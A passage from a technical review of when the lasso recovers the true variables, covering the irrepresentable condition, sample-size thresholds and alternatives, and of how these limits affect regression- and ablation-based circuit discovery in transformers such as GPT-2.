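| Lasso, penalty $\lambda$ | $\lambda \ge 4/3$ | $1/3 \le \lambda < 4/3$ | $0 < \lambda < 1/3$ | never |
| ℓ0, price $\mu$ | $\mu > 8/9$ | $1/9 < \mu < 8/9$ | never | $0 < \mu < 1/9$ |

Both penalties return the wrong variable over a wide range of penalty strengths, but only the ℓ0 penalty also has a range that works. Stronger effects widen that range. If both true coefficients are 10, its upper limit rises from 1/9 to 100/9. For the lasso, making the coefficients ten times larger only stretches the path by a factor of ten, and $x_3$ is still selected at the end of it.

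### How often the condition holds

The condition can hold even when the variables are highly correlated. If every pair has the same positive correlation $r$ and the $s$ true coefficients are all positive, then $Q_j = sr/(1+(s-1)r)$, which is below 1 for every $r$ below 1. With two true variables and $r = 0.9$, $Q_j$ is about 0.95. The lasso fails when an irrelevant variable is correlated with the true ones more strongly than they are with each other, and these correlations combine to push $Q_j$ above 1.

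Small correlations with many true variables can add up and lead the lasso to select an irrelevant variable. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2013) extends the three-variable design to $s$ independent true variables, all with positive coefficients, and one irrelevant variable with correlation $a$ to each of them. The lasso includes the irrelevant variable with high probability when $a$ exceeds $1/s$. With 100 true variables, correlations of 0.011 are enough, which are too small to look suspicious in a pairwise check. Almost 99 percent of the irrelevant variable's variance is then unrelated to the true variables.

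Since nobody knows the signs of the true coefficients beforehand, a cautious analyst would want the condition to hold for every combination of signs. Zhao and Yu prove that it does if every pairwise correlation is below $c/(2s-1)$ in absolute value for some constant $c$ less than 1. For 26 true variables, that means correlations under about 0.02. They also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting, took all the true coefficients as positive, and counted how many matrices met the condition. With 8 variables, one of them true, all did. With 32 variables, 8 of them true, 22.3 percent did. With 256 variables, 19.5 percent did when 32 were true, and none did when 64 or more were true. These results suggest that the condition can't be taken for granted in large problems, though random matrices don't model any particular dataset.

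Violating it has clear effects at moderate sample sizes too. In another simulation, with 100 observations of 32 variables and little noise, Zhao and Yu ran the lasso 1,000 times on each of 100 random designs and checked whether any $\lambda$ gave the right variables and signs. One nearly always did when the largest $|Q_j|$ was below 0.8, but almost never when it was above 1.3.

### Good predictions from the wrong variables

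In the three-variable example, $x_3$ alone explains 8/9 of the variance of $y$. When the lasso selects all three variables, its prediction error has variance $3\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the coefficients are $(0.97, 0.97, 0.03)$ and the error variance is 0.0003, out of a total variance of 2. The model predicts $y$ almost perfectly even though its support is wrong.

The lasso's coefficients are also nearly right. Meinshausen and Yu show that they converge to the true ones even without the irrepresentable condition, as long as small sets of variables are not too close to linearly dependent. The lasso then keeps every important variable with high probability, and any irrelevant variables it adds have small coefficients. So prediction, estimation and selection are separate goals, and the irrepresentable condition matters only for selection.

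Cross-validation, the usual way to choose $\lambda$, makes the conflict worse because it picks the $\lambda$ whose model best predicts held-out data. A $\lambda$ high enough to exclude every irrelevant variable also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones, which hurts prediction, so the best predictor tends to use a lower $\lambda$ and include some irrelevant variables. Zhao and Yu cite a proof by Leng and colleagues that the lasso tuned for the most accurate coefficients doesn't select variables consistently, even when they are all uncorrelated.

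### The range of λ and the smallest detectable coefficient

Even when the irrepresentable condition holds with some margin, the true coefficients must also be large enough to keep their signs after shrinkage, which is called the minimum-signal condition. The lasso subtracts $\lambda\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)$ from them. If the variables are uncorrelated, this shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$, so any true coefficient smaller than $\lambda$ in magnitude goes to zero. The condition therefore limits how large $\lambda$ can be.

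Noise sets the floor. Each irrelevant variable has a chance covariance with the noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $p-s$ such covariances is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(p-s)}{n}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is lower than this, the lasso is likely to select at least one irrelevant variable. With 1,000 observations, 1,000 variables and $\sigma = 1$, the minimum $\lambda$ is about 0.12, so the lasso can't reliably keep a true coefficient of 0.1 and still exclude every irrelevant variable. When $|Q_j|$ is greater than zero, the minimum rises in proportion to $1/\eta$.

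Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues (2011), in *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by ℓ1 minimization*, derive explicit constants for independent Gaussian variables. In the units used here, their penalty is slightly above $\sigma\sqrt{2\log p/n}$, and their proof requires every true coefficient to be at least 5.5 times the penalty. The factor of 5.5 may well be larger than necessary, but the dependence on $n$ is close to the best possible. Javanmard and Montanari point out that no test can reliably distinguish a coefficient much smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt n$ from zero.

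### How much data the lasso needs

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found the sample size at which the lasso switches from failure to success. For independent Gaussian variables it is

$$n \approx 2s\log(p-s)+s+1.$$

If $n$ exceeds this threshold by any fixed percentage, and $\lambda$ and the true coefficients are in the right range, the probability that the lasso selects exactly the right variables goes to 1 as the problem grows. If $n$ is below the threshold by any fixed percentage, that probability goes to 0 for every choice of $\lambda$.

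The threshold turns out to be the irrepresentable condition again. Independent variables have no correlations in the population, so every $Q_j$ should be zero. In a finite sample there are chance correlations, and given the data on the true variables, $Q_j$ is normal with mean zero and variance close to $s/(n-s-1)$. The largest of $p-s$ such quantities is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s\log(p-s)}{n-s-1}},$$

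and requiring this to be below 1 gives Wainwright's formula.

By this formula, finding 10 true variables among 1,000 takes 149 observations, and finding 10 among a million takes 287. A thousandfold increase in irrelevant variables therefore less than doubles the data needed, while doubling the number of true variables roughly doubles it. In Wainwright's simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rises steeply from zero around the predicted point, and more steeply for larger problems. When the variables are correlated but still satisfy the condition, there are separate bounds for failure and success, with a gap between them.

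Wainwright notes that when the true variables are a vanishing fraction of the total, no algorithm, not even an exhaustive search of every subset, can improve on the number of observations the lasso needs by more than a constant factor. When the true variables are a fixed fraction of the total and their coefficients are large enough, exhaustive search needs only a number of observations proportional to $p$, while the lasso needs more.

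### False selections among independent variables

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) study that second regime in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. They simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent Gaussian variables, 200 of which had a coefficient of 4, with noise of variance 1. Finding the 200 true variables should be easy, because ordinary least squares almost always gives them the 200 largest coefficients.

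The lasso did much worse, and no single $\lambda$ separated the true variables from the irrelevant ones. Over 100 runs, as $\lambda$ fell, the first irrelevant variable entered after an average of only about 32 true ones. By the time the last true variable entered, between 22 and 54 irrelevant ones were already in, and on average 15 percent of the selected variables were irrelevant.

Su and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, because the part of each coefficient that the lasso removes stays in the residual. This remainder is small when there are only a few true variables, but with 200 it adds up and behaves like extra noise. Some irrelevant variables correlate with it by chance strongly enough that the lasso selects them. The remainder comes from the signals, so it grows in proportion to their strength.

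The variance formula for $Q_j$ gives a rough estimate of the number of false selections. The variance here is 200/809, so the standard deviation is about 0.5, and around 4.4 percent of the 800 irrelevant variables, or 35, should have $|Q_j|$ above 1. With 200 true selections, 35 false ones would also make up 15 percent of the total. This calculation ignores the noise and the way false variables affect each other, so the match is probably partly luck. Wainwright's formula requires about 2,875 observations in this setting, nearly three times the number used, so the two results don't conflict.

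Su and colleagues prove that the problem persists in the limit as the number of variables grows, if the fraction of true variables and the number of observations per variable stay constant. For each share of true variables found, there is a minimum share of false selections that no point on the lasso path can get below, even without noise and even if the analyst picks $\lambda$ after looking at the data. With 0.3 observations per variable and 15 percent of the variables true, the lasso can't find more than about 68 percent of the true variables at any $\lambda$. Ranking variables by their individual covariance with $y$ has the same defect, because the other true variables act as noise for the one being scored.

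The lasso does better on sparser problems, but it still selects false variables near Wainwright's threshold. One problem had 18 true variables among 1,000 and 250 observations, slightly fewer than the 267 that Wainwright's formula requires. Although the true coefficients were far above the noise, an average of 13.4 percent of the lasso's selections were false by the time it had found all 18. Without noise, it achieved perfect recovery in 75 percent of runs. Later methods such as stability selection and knockoffs are designed to limit false selections rather than recover the exact set of variables.

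### What the alternatives repair

Thresholding removes the false variables that the lasso adds with small coefficients. In the three-variable example, the false variable's coefficient, $3\lambda$, is smaller than the true variables' coefficients, $1-3\lambda$, whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/6. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the coefficients are $(0.7, 0.7, 0.3)$, so a cutoff of 0.5 selects the right variables. Thresholding works if the true coefficients are clearly larger than the errors in the false ones, and if the researcher knows roughly where to set the cutoff.

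Javanmard and Montanari refit the lasso's selected variables by least squares to undo the shrinkage, then keep the $s$ largest coefficients, where $s$ is the number of true variables and must be known in advance. In the example, refitting gives exactly $(1, 1, 0)$ for any $\lambda$ below 1/3. In their design, the procedure tolerates correlations up to nearly $1/\sqrt s$, while the lasso alone tolerates them only up to $1/s$. But refitting can't restore a true variable that the lasso has dropped, as happens at $\lambda = 1/2$, where the lasso keeps only $x_3$.

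If there are more observations than variables, one can threshold the least-squares coefficients instead of using the lasso. Zhao and Yu note that for a fixed number of variables, thresholding selects the right variables consistently without the irrepresentable condition. In their simulations, the lasso did no better with large samples but seemed to have an advantage with small ones. Least squares isn't defined when there are more variables than observations.

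Zou's adaptive lasso changes the prices. It takes a first estimate $\tilde b$ and, in its simplest form, charges $\lambda/|\tilde b_j|$ per unit for variable $j$, so a variable that looked small the first time becomes expensive. If $w_j$ is the price of variable $j$ relative to $\lambda$, the condition for excluding $x_3$ becomes

$$\tfrac23 w_1+\tfrac23 w_2\le w_3.$$

With the lasso at $\lambda = 0.1$ as the first estimate, the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 3.3, so the second round can select exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. A first estimate with $\lambda$ above 1/7 would not have been good enough. Zou proves that the adaptive lasso performs as well as if the true model were known in advance, which statisticians call the oracle property. The guarantee depends on a good first estimate, and Javanmard and Montanari note that it covers only a fixed number of variables as the amount of data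 grows. It also treats the true coefficients as fixed during that growth. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* gives the standard objection that such fixed-parameter results can badly misdescribe how a selection method behaves in practice. One would expect this problem when a coefficient is near the limit of detection.

The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, $\tfrac12\lambda_2\lVert b\rVert_2^2$. If two variables are exact copies, the lasso penalty is the same however a coefficient is split between them, so the lasso may drop either. The squared penalty is smallest when the split is even, so the elastic net keeps both. This helps if one wants the whole group rather than an arbitrary member. It doesn't help with $x_3$, because the extra penalty shrinks the true coefficients further. The part of each that remains in the residual grows from $\lambda$ to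 $(\lambda+\lambda_2)/(1+\lambda_2)$, and the covariance of $x_3$ with the residual is 4/3 of that, even further above $\lambda$ than before.

Best-subset selection, which applies the ℓ0 penalty to every subset, removes the shrinkage. Su and colleagues prove that in their setting, provided there are more observations than true variables, its share of false selections goes to zero and it finds all the true variables as the signals grow. It needs the right penalty per variable, though. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, show that the classical criteria AIC and BIC are both ℓ0 penalties. In the units used here, AIC's penalty is $\sigma^2/n$ per variable and BIC's is $\sigma^2\log n/(2n)$. A single irrelevant variable reduces the misfit by more than AIC's penalty about 16 percent of the time by chance, no matter how much data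 there is. For BIC, this happens under 1 percent of the time at $n = 1{,}000$, and less often as $n$ grows.

The search is also NP-hard in general. One compromise is to run the lasso first and then search only subsets of the variables it keeps. Another is to use a penalty such as SCAD, which behaves like ℓ1 for small coefficients but flattens for large ones, leaving them nearly unshrunk. This penalty is not convex, so an optimizer can get stuck in a local minimum.

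Even an exhaustive search can recover the true variables only if no smaller set fits as well. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) uses a design with four independent true variables and a fifth, irrelevant one that has correlation $\rho$ with each. If all four coefficients are 1, the lasso fails once $\rho$ exceeds 1/4. Best subset still succeeds at $\rho = 0.49$, but only if the penalty per variable is below about 0.026, and noisy data may require a higher penalty to keep out irrelevant variables. At $\rho = 1/2$, the fifth variable is exactly half the sum of the other four, so $y = 2x_5$ and best subset selects $x_5$ alone at every penalty low enough to select anything. More data wouldn't help, because this equation fits as well as the four-variable one that generated the data.

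## Predicting a component's activity from earlier components

CircuitLasso, a regression method from Yin and colleagues, is the most direct way to apply the lasso to a network. It ablates nothing, so its evidence is observational and shows only which activities vary together. An ablation is an intervention, so it can show what happens to one component when another changes.

If $X$ has a row for each component and a column for each prompt, CircuitLasso minimizes

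$$\lVert X - A^\top X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

The first term adds up the squared errors in predicting every component from the others, and the second is the lasso penalty. A nonzero $A_{ij}$ is an edge from component $i$ to component $j$. Without further constraints, every component could predict itself, so the edges must not form cycles. Enforcing this usually takes a lot of computation, but a transformer computes its components in a known order. Yin and colleagues sort the components by layer, with attention before the MLP, and fix at zero every coefficient that doesn't run from an earlier location to a later one. This makes $A$ block upper triangular, meaning that all the remaining coefficients lie in blocks above the diagonal. The problem then splits into a separate lasso for each component, with all earlier components as candidate predictors.

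The same regression works on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often describe what such a feature represents. Yin and colleagues use dictionaries of 32,768 features for each layer of GPT-2 small, which gives about a billion possible edges between two consecutive layers, too many to test individually by ablation. CircuitLasso instead predicts the features of one layer from those of an earlier layer, and a last regression predicts a label for the whole sentence from the final layer's features.

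### What a linear fit to a nonlinear network finds

Yin and colleagues write that this model's assumptions of linearity, no omitted causes and independent noise hold only approximately in a transformer, and they don't appeal to identifiability theorems. They want to recover only the "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which. But they write, without citing a theorem, that the lasso preserves support recovery "up to constants" under moderate misspecification.

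The closest result is probably in *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (Neykov, Liu and Cai, 2015). The response is an unknown function of noise and one weighted sum of the variables, $y=f(x^\top\beta,\varepsilon)$. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the best linear fit has coefficients $c_0\beta$ for some constant $c_0$, so its support is exactly right as long as $c_0$ isn't zero. Neykov and colleagues prove that the lasso can then recover this support.

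Their theorem also requires noise that is independent of the variables, large enough coefficients and the irrepresentable condition. They add that one shouldn't expect to weaken this last condition, because it is necessary even when the model is linear. So the claim about misspecification doesn't follow unless someone checks the condition, which Yin and colleagues don't report doing.

The constant can also be zero. *Finite-Smoothing Efficiency and Inference in Single-Index Models* (2026) gives the example of an even function, such as $y=z^2$, when $z$ is Gaussian with mean zero. If the mean is $\mu$ instead, the best linear fit has slope $2\mu$. An edge can therefore appear on one set of prompts but not on another, even though the network is the same.

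*High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models* (Bühlmann and van de Geer, 2015) covers linear fits to any function of the variables. If the variables are Gaussian, each nonzero coefficient in the best linear fit belongs to a variable the function uses. A variable the function uses can still have a coefficient of zero, as both variables do in the paper's example, $\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$. An attention head also multiplies, because it weights the information it copies by an attention score. A linear fit can pick up the copied information through the average score, but it may miss whatever makes the score vary.

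When the variables aren't Gaussian, a nonzero coefficient can belong to a component that isn't an input to the target. Suppose two neurons in different layers both apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the same earlier component $x_1$, so their activities are identical. In a regression for the later neuron, the earlier neuron is a perfect linear predictor and $x_1$ isn't, so the lasso selects the earlier neuron instead of $x_1$. SAE features are far from Gaussian because they are zero on most tokens.

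### Causes outside the regression

The residual stream carries every earlier contribution forward, including those of components that the researcher didn't record. Suppose a late component $v$ copies an unrecorded signal $h$ with variance 1. An earlier component $u=(h+e)/\sqrt2$ also carries $h$, mixed with independent noise $e$ of variance 1, but $v$ doesn't read $u$. Regressing $v$ on $u$ still gives a coefficient of about 0.71, however many prompts one uses. Recording $h$ and adding it to the regression would bring the coefficient on $u$ to zero.

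Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, work out the general case. If hidden causes $H$ affect the response with coefficients $\delta$, then the data reveal only $\beta+b$, where

$$b=\mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,H)\,\delta .$$

The true coefficients $\beta$ are not identifiable unless $b$ has some special structure. For example, the hidden cause might affect very many variables, so that each gets only a small part of the false weight. With 99 noisy copies of $h$ instead of one, each copy's coefficient is 0.014.

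Yin and colleagues argue that the ℓ1 penalty filters out weak dependencies, including those due to omitted parents, but it doesn't do so here. The lasso adds variables according to their covariance with the residual. Each of the 99 copies has a covariance of 0.71 with $v$, so with unlimited data the lasso selects all 99 at every $\lambda$ below 0.71.

Ćevid and colleagues address this with the Trim transform, which caps the singular values of the data matrix at their median before the lasso runs. This weakens the directions in which many variables move together. In the example, it reduces each covariance from 0.71 to 0.007, and a modest penalty then removes all 99 false coefficients. If only one or two components carried $h$, their false coefficients would stay large and trimming wouldn't help much. CircuitLasso has no such step, and nobody seems to have established whether hidden causes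 in transformers are more often carried by many components or by only a few.

The error term is a related problem. A network given the same prompt twice produces the same activations, so there is no noise in the usual sense. Yin and colleagues call their error term linearization error, the part of a component's activity that the best linear fit misses. Least squares makes this error uncorrelated with the predictors by moving the coefficients from $\beta$ to $\beta+b$. That does not satisfy the theorems, because the error measured from $\beta$, the coefficients of the components that $v$ really reads, is still correlated with the predictors.

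Fan and Liao (2012) prove in *Endogeneity in high dimensions* that, in that situation, penalized least squares can't reliably both estimate the true coefficients and exclude all the irrelevant variables, even if the error is correlated with just one irrelevant variable. The result covers both the lasso and SCAD. They simulated 200 observations of 50 variables, 5 of them true, with the irrelevant ones correlated with the error. With a low penalty, SCAD selected all 5 true variables and about 35 irrelevant ones. Raising the penalty tenfold reduced the irrelevant ones to 2.6 on average, but also excluded an average of more than one true variable.

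### What the order of computation settles

*Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Shojaie and Michailidis, 2009) studied nearly the same estimator, with gene regulation as one application. Without a known order, observational data may not be enough to determine which way an edge points. Two unrelated causes of a common effect also look connected once the effect is in the regression. Regressing each variable only on those before it in a known order avoids both problems. In one simulation with 50 variables and 100 observations, a method that ignored direction had a false positive rate of 8 percent, compared with 1 percent for the ordered lasso.

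Even when the order is known, their theorem for the lasso requires the irrepresentable condition to hold at every node and each variable to have some variance left after conditioning on the earlier ones. A transformer component has no variance left if we record all its inputs. Only nonlinearity and unrecorded inputs keep it from being an exact linear combination of earlier components.

The residual stream makes the irrepresentable condition hard to satisfy, because later components read sums of earlier components' outputs. Suppose heads $x_1$ and $x_2$ write to the stream in an early layer, a middle component $x_3$ reads both, and a late component $y$ reads both but not $x_3$. With suitable weights, this is the three-variable example, where the lasso selects $x_3$ at every useful penalty. Restricting the candidates to components before $y$ does not exclude $x_3$, because it lies between the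 true inputs and $y$.

The condition fails more easily when $y$ has more inputs, as in Javanmard and Montanari's design. If $y$ depends on nine independent components with equal weights, and $x_3$ depends on the same nine in the same proportions, the condition fails once those components account for more than a ninth of $x_3$'s variance.

This assumes that $x_3$ and $y$ weight their inputs with the same signs. If the signs are unrelated and there are many inputs, $Q_3$ is roughly normal with mean zero, and its variance equals the share of $x_3$'s variance that comes from those inputs. If that share is a quarter, $x_3$ violates the condition about 4.6 percent of the time. The risk is small for one component, but the lasso succeeds only if every irrelevant component satisfies the condition, and a large model has thousands of them.

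Shojaie and Michailidis prove that the adaptive lasso doesn't need the irrepresentable condition, although it requires a sparser graph. CircuitLasso, however, uses the ordinary lasso.

### Accuracy on small circuits

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. They measured the structural Hamming distance (the number of true edges missed plus the number of false edges added) on 16 synthetic tasks and IOI.

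| Method | Mean distance, all 17 tasks | Edges added, 16 synthetic tasks | Edges missed, 16 synthetic tasks | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 33.7 s |
| Empty graph | | 0 | 3.31 | |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. A nonlinear version reached a mean distance of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

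The distances are large relative to the circuits, which have only 2 to 8 edges in the synthetic tasks. The last row of the table gives the distances for an empty graph, which has no edges. On the 16 synthetic tasks, CircuitLasso averages about 2.3 errors, one fewer than the empty graph. None of the methods recovers any of the 16 circuits exactly. Nine of the circuits have two edges, and CircuitLasso finds one of the two in seven of them and neither in the other two. On one of the eight-edge circuits, it misses six edges and adds five incorrect ones, making 11 errors where the empty graph would make 8.

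Missed edges make up 81 percent of CircuitLasso's errors on the synthetic tasks. Yin and colleagues consider this the better kind of error and call the result a conservative map. The lack of interventions probably isn't the main reason for the misses, because EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching and still gets the same distance on 11 of the 16 tasks. The low number of false edges is only weak evidence that the irrepresentable condition holds in larger models, because a circuit with two edges has few of the components that cause problems, which are those that read several others.

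### A false edge from hunger to "himself"

One application to SAE features removes gender bias from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. Yin and colleagues fit a sparse classifier to the features of one layer, pick out by hand the features that track gender, and set them to zero. With Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso reached 81.5 percent accuracy on balanced data, against 70.8 percent for an ordinary classifier and 77.1 percent for SHIFT, a method that finds features through interventions. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. Retraining the classifier afterwards brought both methods to 96 percent or more. The result is useful, but it involves only one layer, so it doesn't test any edges between components.

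The edges appear in a case study on GPT-2 small that uses 8,551 sentences from linguistics publications, whose authors had marked each sentence as acceptable or not. The last regression predicts those human judgments, so it doesn't directly explain GPT-2's own output. Yin and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave this regression its best test accuracy, 72.8 percent. A classifier with almost no weight on any feature reached 69.1 percent. As with cross-validation, a penalty that gives good predictions doesn't necessarily select the right variables.

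The regressions between layers produced an edge from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In one of these sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active at "himself". GPT-2's attention uses only earlier words, so nothing the network computes at "hungry" can affect the feature there. But the method averages each feature over the whole sentence before fitting the regression, which removes word order and leaves only the fact that both features were active.

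Co-occurrence is then enough to create the edge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences mention hunger, and 20 of those contain a "-self" word, compared with 80 of the other 950. The hunger feature raises the predicted chance of a "-self" word from about 8 to 40 percent, even though neither feature influences the other. A layer-11 feature that responded to every "-self" word would make the hunger feature redundant, but the one in the recovered circuit responds only to "himself", so other features probably still help predict "itself" and "myself".

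Yin and colleagues also ablate edges, but they do it by setting coefficients to zero in their linear regression. That changes the regression's prediction whether or not GPT-2 uses the edge. To test whether GPT-2 uses it, one would have to remove the hunger feature from layer 11, rerun layer 12, and see whether the "-self" feature changes.

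## Redundant components and the choice of ablations

Ablating a component directly tests whether the output depends on it, but the result varies with which other components remain in the network and what replaces the missing activity. This is most problematic when components are redundant.

### Copies, backups, parallel paths and cancelling pairs

Copies do the same job at the same time, and the output needs only one of them. Parallel paths are copies that each consist of several components, like the two subcircuits in the OR network.

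A backup component contributes to the output only when another component is missing. Suppose an input $x$ is 0 or 1, a primary component computes $P = x$, a backup computes $Q = x(1-P)$, and the output is $P+Q$. In the intact network, $Q$ is always 0. If a researcher sets $P$ to zero, $Q$ becomes $x$ and the output stays the same.

Suppose the network also has a dead component that feeds the output in the same way as $Q$ but is 0 whatever happens to $P$. In the intact network, this component and $Q$ have the same activity and the same gradient, and removing either one has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score built only from these three measurements can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

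The contributions of a cancelling pair, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the six-node network, sum to zero, so removing one changes the output but removing both doesn't. In real networks the cancellation is partial. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their outputs on prompts about unrelated names, which lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but lower it when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

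### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup name movers by removing the three main name movers together and looking for heads that then had a large direct effect on the answer. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads changes the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' individual effects.

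McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) saw something similar in whole layers. When a model recalls a fact, removing one attention layer makes another attention layer's effect grow. This surprised them because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the robustness looks like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) then showed that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair varies a lot between prompts. It is usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than replaces the lost effect. They traced part of it to the final layer normalization, which rescales everything when a component is removed, and part to small sets of neurons.

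Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when a component is ablated, often no spare part switches on to replace it. They studied four models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed that signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured what 81 later directions (single neurons and similar units) contributed. Of the 81, 68 responded roughly linearly, whereas a part that switches on would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). Most of the 68 are what they call counterweights, whose support for the verdict rises as the signal falls. The counterweights featured in the paper oppose the verdict in the intact model, and removing the main neuron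 mostly stops that opposition. Each is therefore one half of a partly cancelling pair rather than a dormant backup. The evidence covers one task in detail, plus seven IOI heads that follow the same rule.

The documented backups in GPT-2 are also a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, of the four that behave most like name movers, three have about the same effect whether or not the main name movers are present. Other heads do act as backups. When the name movers are removed, one head's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switches from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

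Finding a backup requires measuring its effect twice, once with the primary components present and once with them removed. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their effect grows after the removal. This ranking puts a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact network. The method needs only two ablation runs per candidate, but someone has to specify the primary components first. When Gong and colleagues instead specified other sets of three heads whose removal does similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance.

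Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living from non-living things, reran EAP-IG on what was left, and recovered almost nothing in any of four models. This search could still have missed a backup spread over very many edges.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) proposes ablating a component twice, once in the circuit running alone and once in the full model. If the ablation does much more damage in the circuit, something outside the circuit was compensating for the component in the full model. This check doesn't require finding the backup first. In a toy model with planted redundancy, it revealed many attention components that a minimal decomposition had missed.

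### Gates with two components

The simplest cases have two components, and an output of 1 or 0 depending on which of them the researcher keeps.

| Kept | OR | AND | XOR | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising removes one of the two components from the full network. This leaves the output of an OR gate unchanged, eliminates the output of an AND gate, and halves the output of an adder. Denoising starts with both components removed and restores one. This produces the full output for an OR gate, none for an AND gate, and half for an adder. Noising alone therefore makes the parts of an OR gate look irrelevant, and denoising alone does the same to the parts of an AND gate.

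*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a search method. It runs one circuit search with noising and one with denoising, then classifies an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and adder if both do. Chen, Yang and colleagues then deleted one or two edges into the same component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Deleting one edge did little damage in OR gates, and deleting a second edge in AND gates added little to the damage from the first. The edges into an OR gate mostly came from heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

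The classification depends on both searches being equally selective. If the noising search keeps more edges, some adder edges will be misclassified as AND edges, so Chen, Yang and colleagues give both searches the same number of edges and assume that this makes them equally selective. Their combined circuits are more complete than circuits from noising alone but no more faithful, as one would expect, since an OR gate works with only one of its inputs.

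Single heads in GPT-2 show the same asymmetry. The most important name mover has an effect of 0.29 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace its output in a normal run, and 2.58 when they restore it in an altered one. It ranks twelfth of 144 heads by the first measure and first by the second. By contrast, the heads that detect repeated names matter in the normal run, but restoring one of them alone in the altered run has almost no effect because the altered prompt has no repeated name to detect.

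Denoising does not find every kind of redundancy, though. In the example with $P$ and $Q$, the activity of the backup, $Q$, is 0 in the normal run, so copying it into an altered run has no effect. One-at-a-time tests miss $Q$ in both directions.

### Regressing the output on random ablations

Running every combination of ablations would answer the question, but there are far too many. An approach that needs fewer runs is to draw random masks, run the network under each one, and regress the output $y$ on the masks. Each mask keeps each component independently with probability $p$. We set $m_j = 1$ if the mask keeps component $j$ and $m_j = 0$ if it removes it.

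Independent draws make the columns of this regression uncorrelated, apart from chance correlations in a finite sample. The irrepresentable condition therefore holds by design, which is a real advantage over regressions on recorded activity. It also makes the coefficients easy to work out:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid m_j=1\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid m_j=0\,].$$

Under OR with $p = 1/2$, the output is 1 if the mask keeps the first component. If the mask removes it, the output is 1 only when the mask keeps the second, which happens half the time, so the coefficient is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. Under AND, the average output is 1/2 with the first component and 0 without it, so the coefficient is again 1/2.

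| Gate | Coefficient of each component | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 |
| AND | $p$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| XOR | $1-2p$ | 0 | −0.8 | −2 |
| Adder | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The interaction is the coefficient of the product $m_1m_2$, which equals the output with both components, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. At $p=1/2$ it is the only term that distinguishes OR, AND and the adder for a particular pair. The intercepts differ too, but a network with many gates has only one intercept, which combines the contributions of all the gates. Under XOR the coefficients of both single components are zero, because keeping a component raises the output as often as it lowers it. A lasso on single components will then select neither, no matter how many masks it gets, although the output depends on both.

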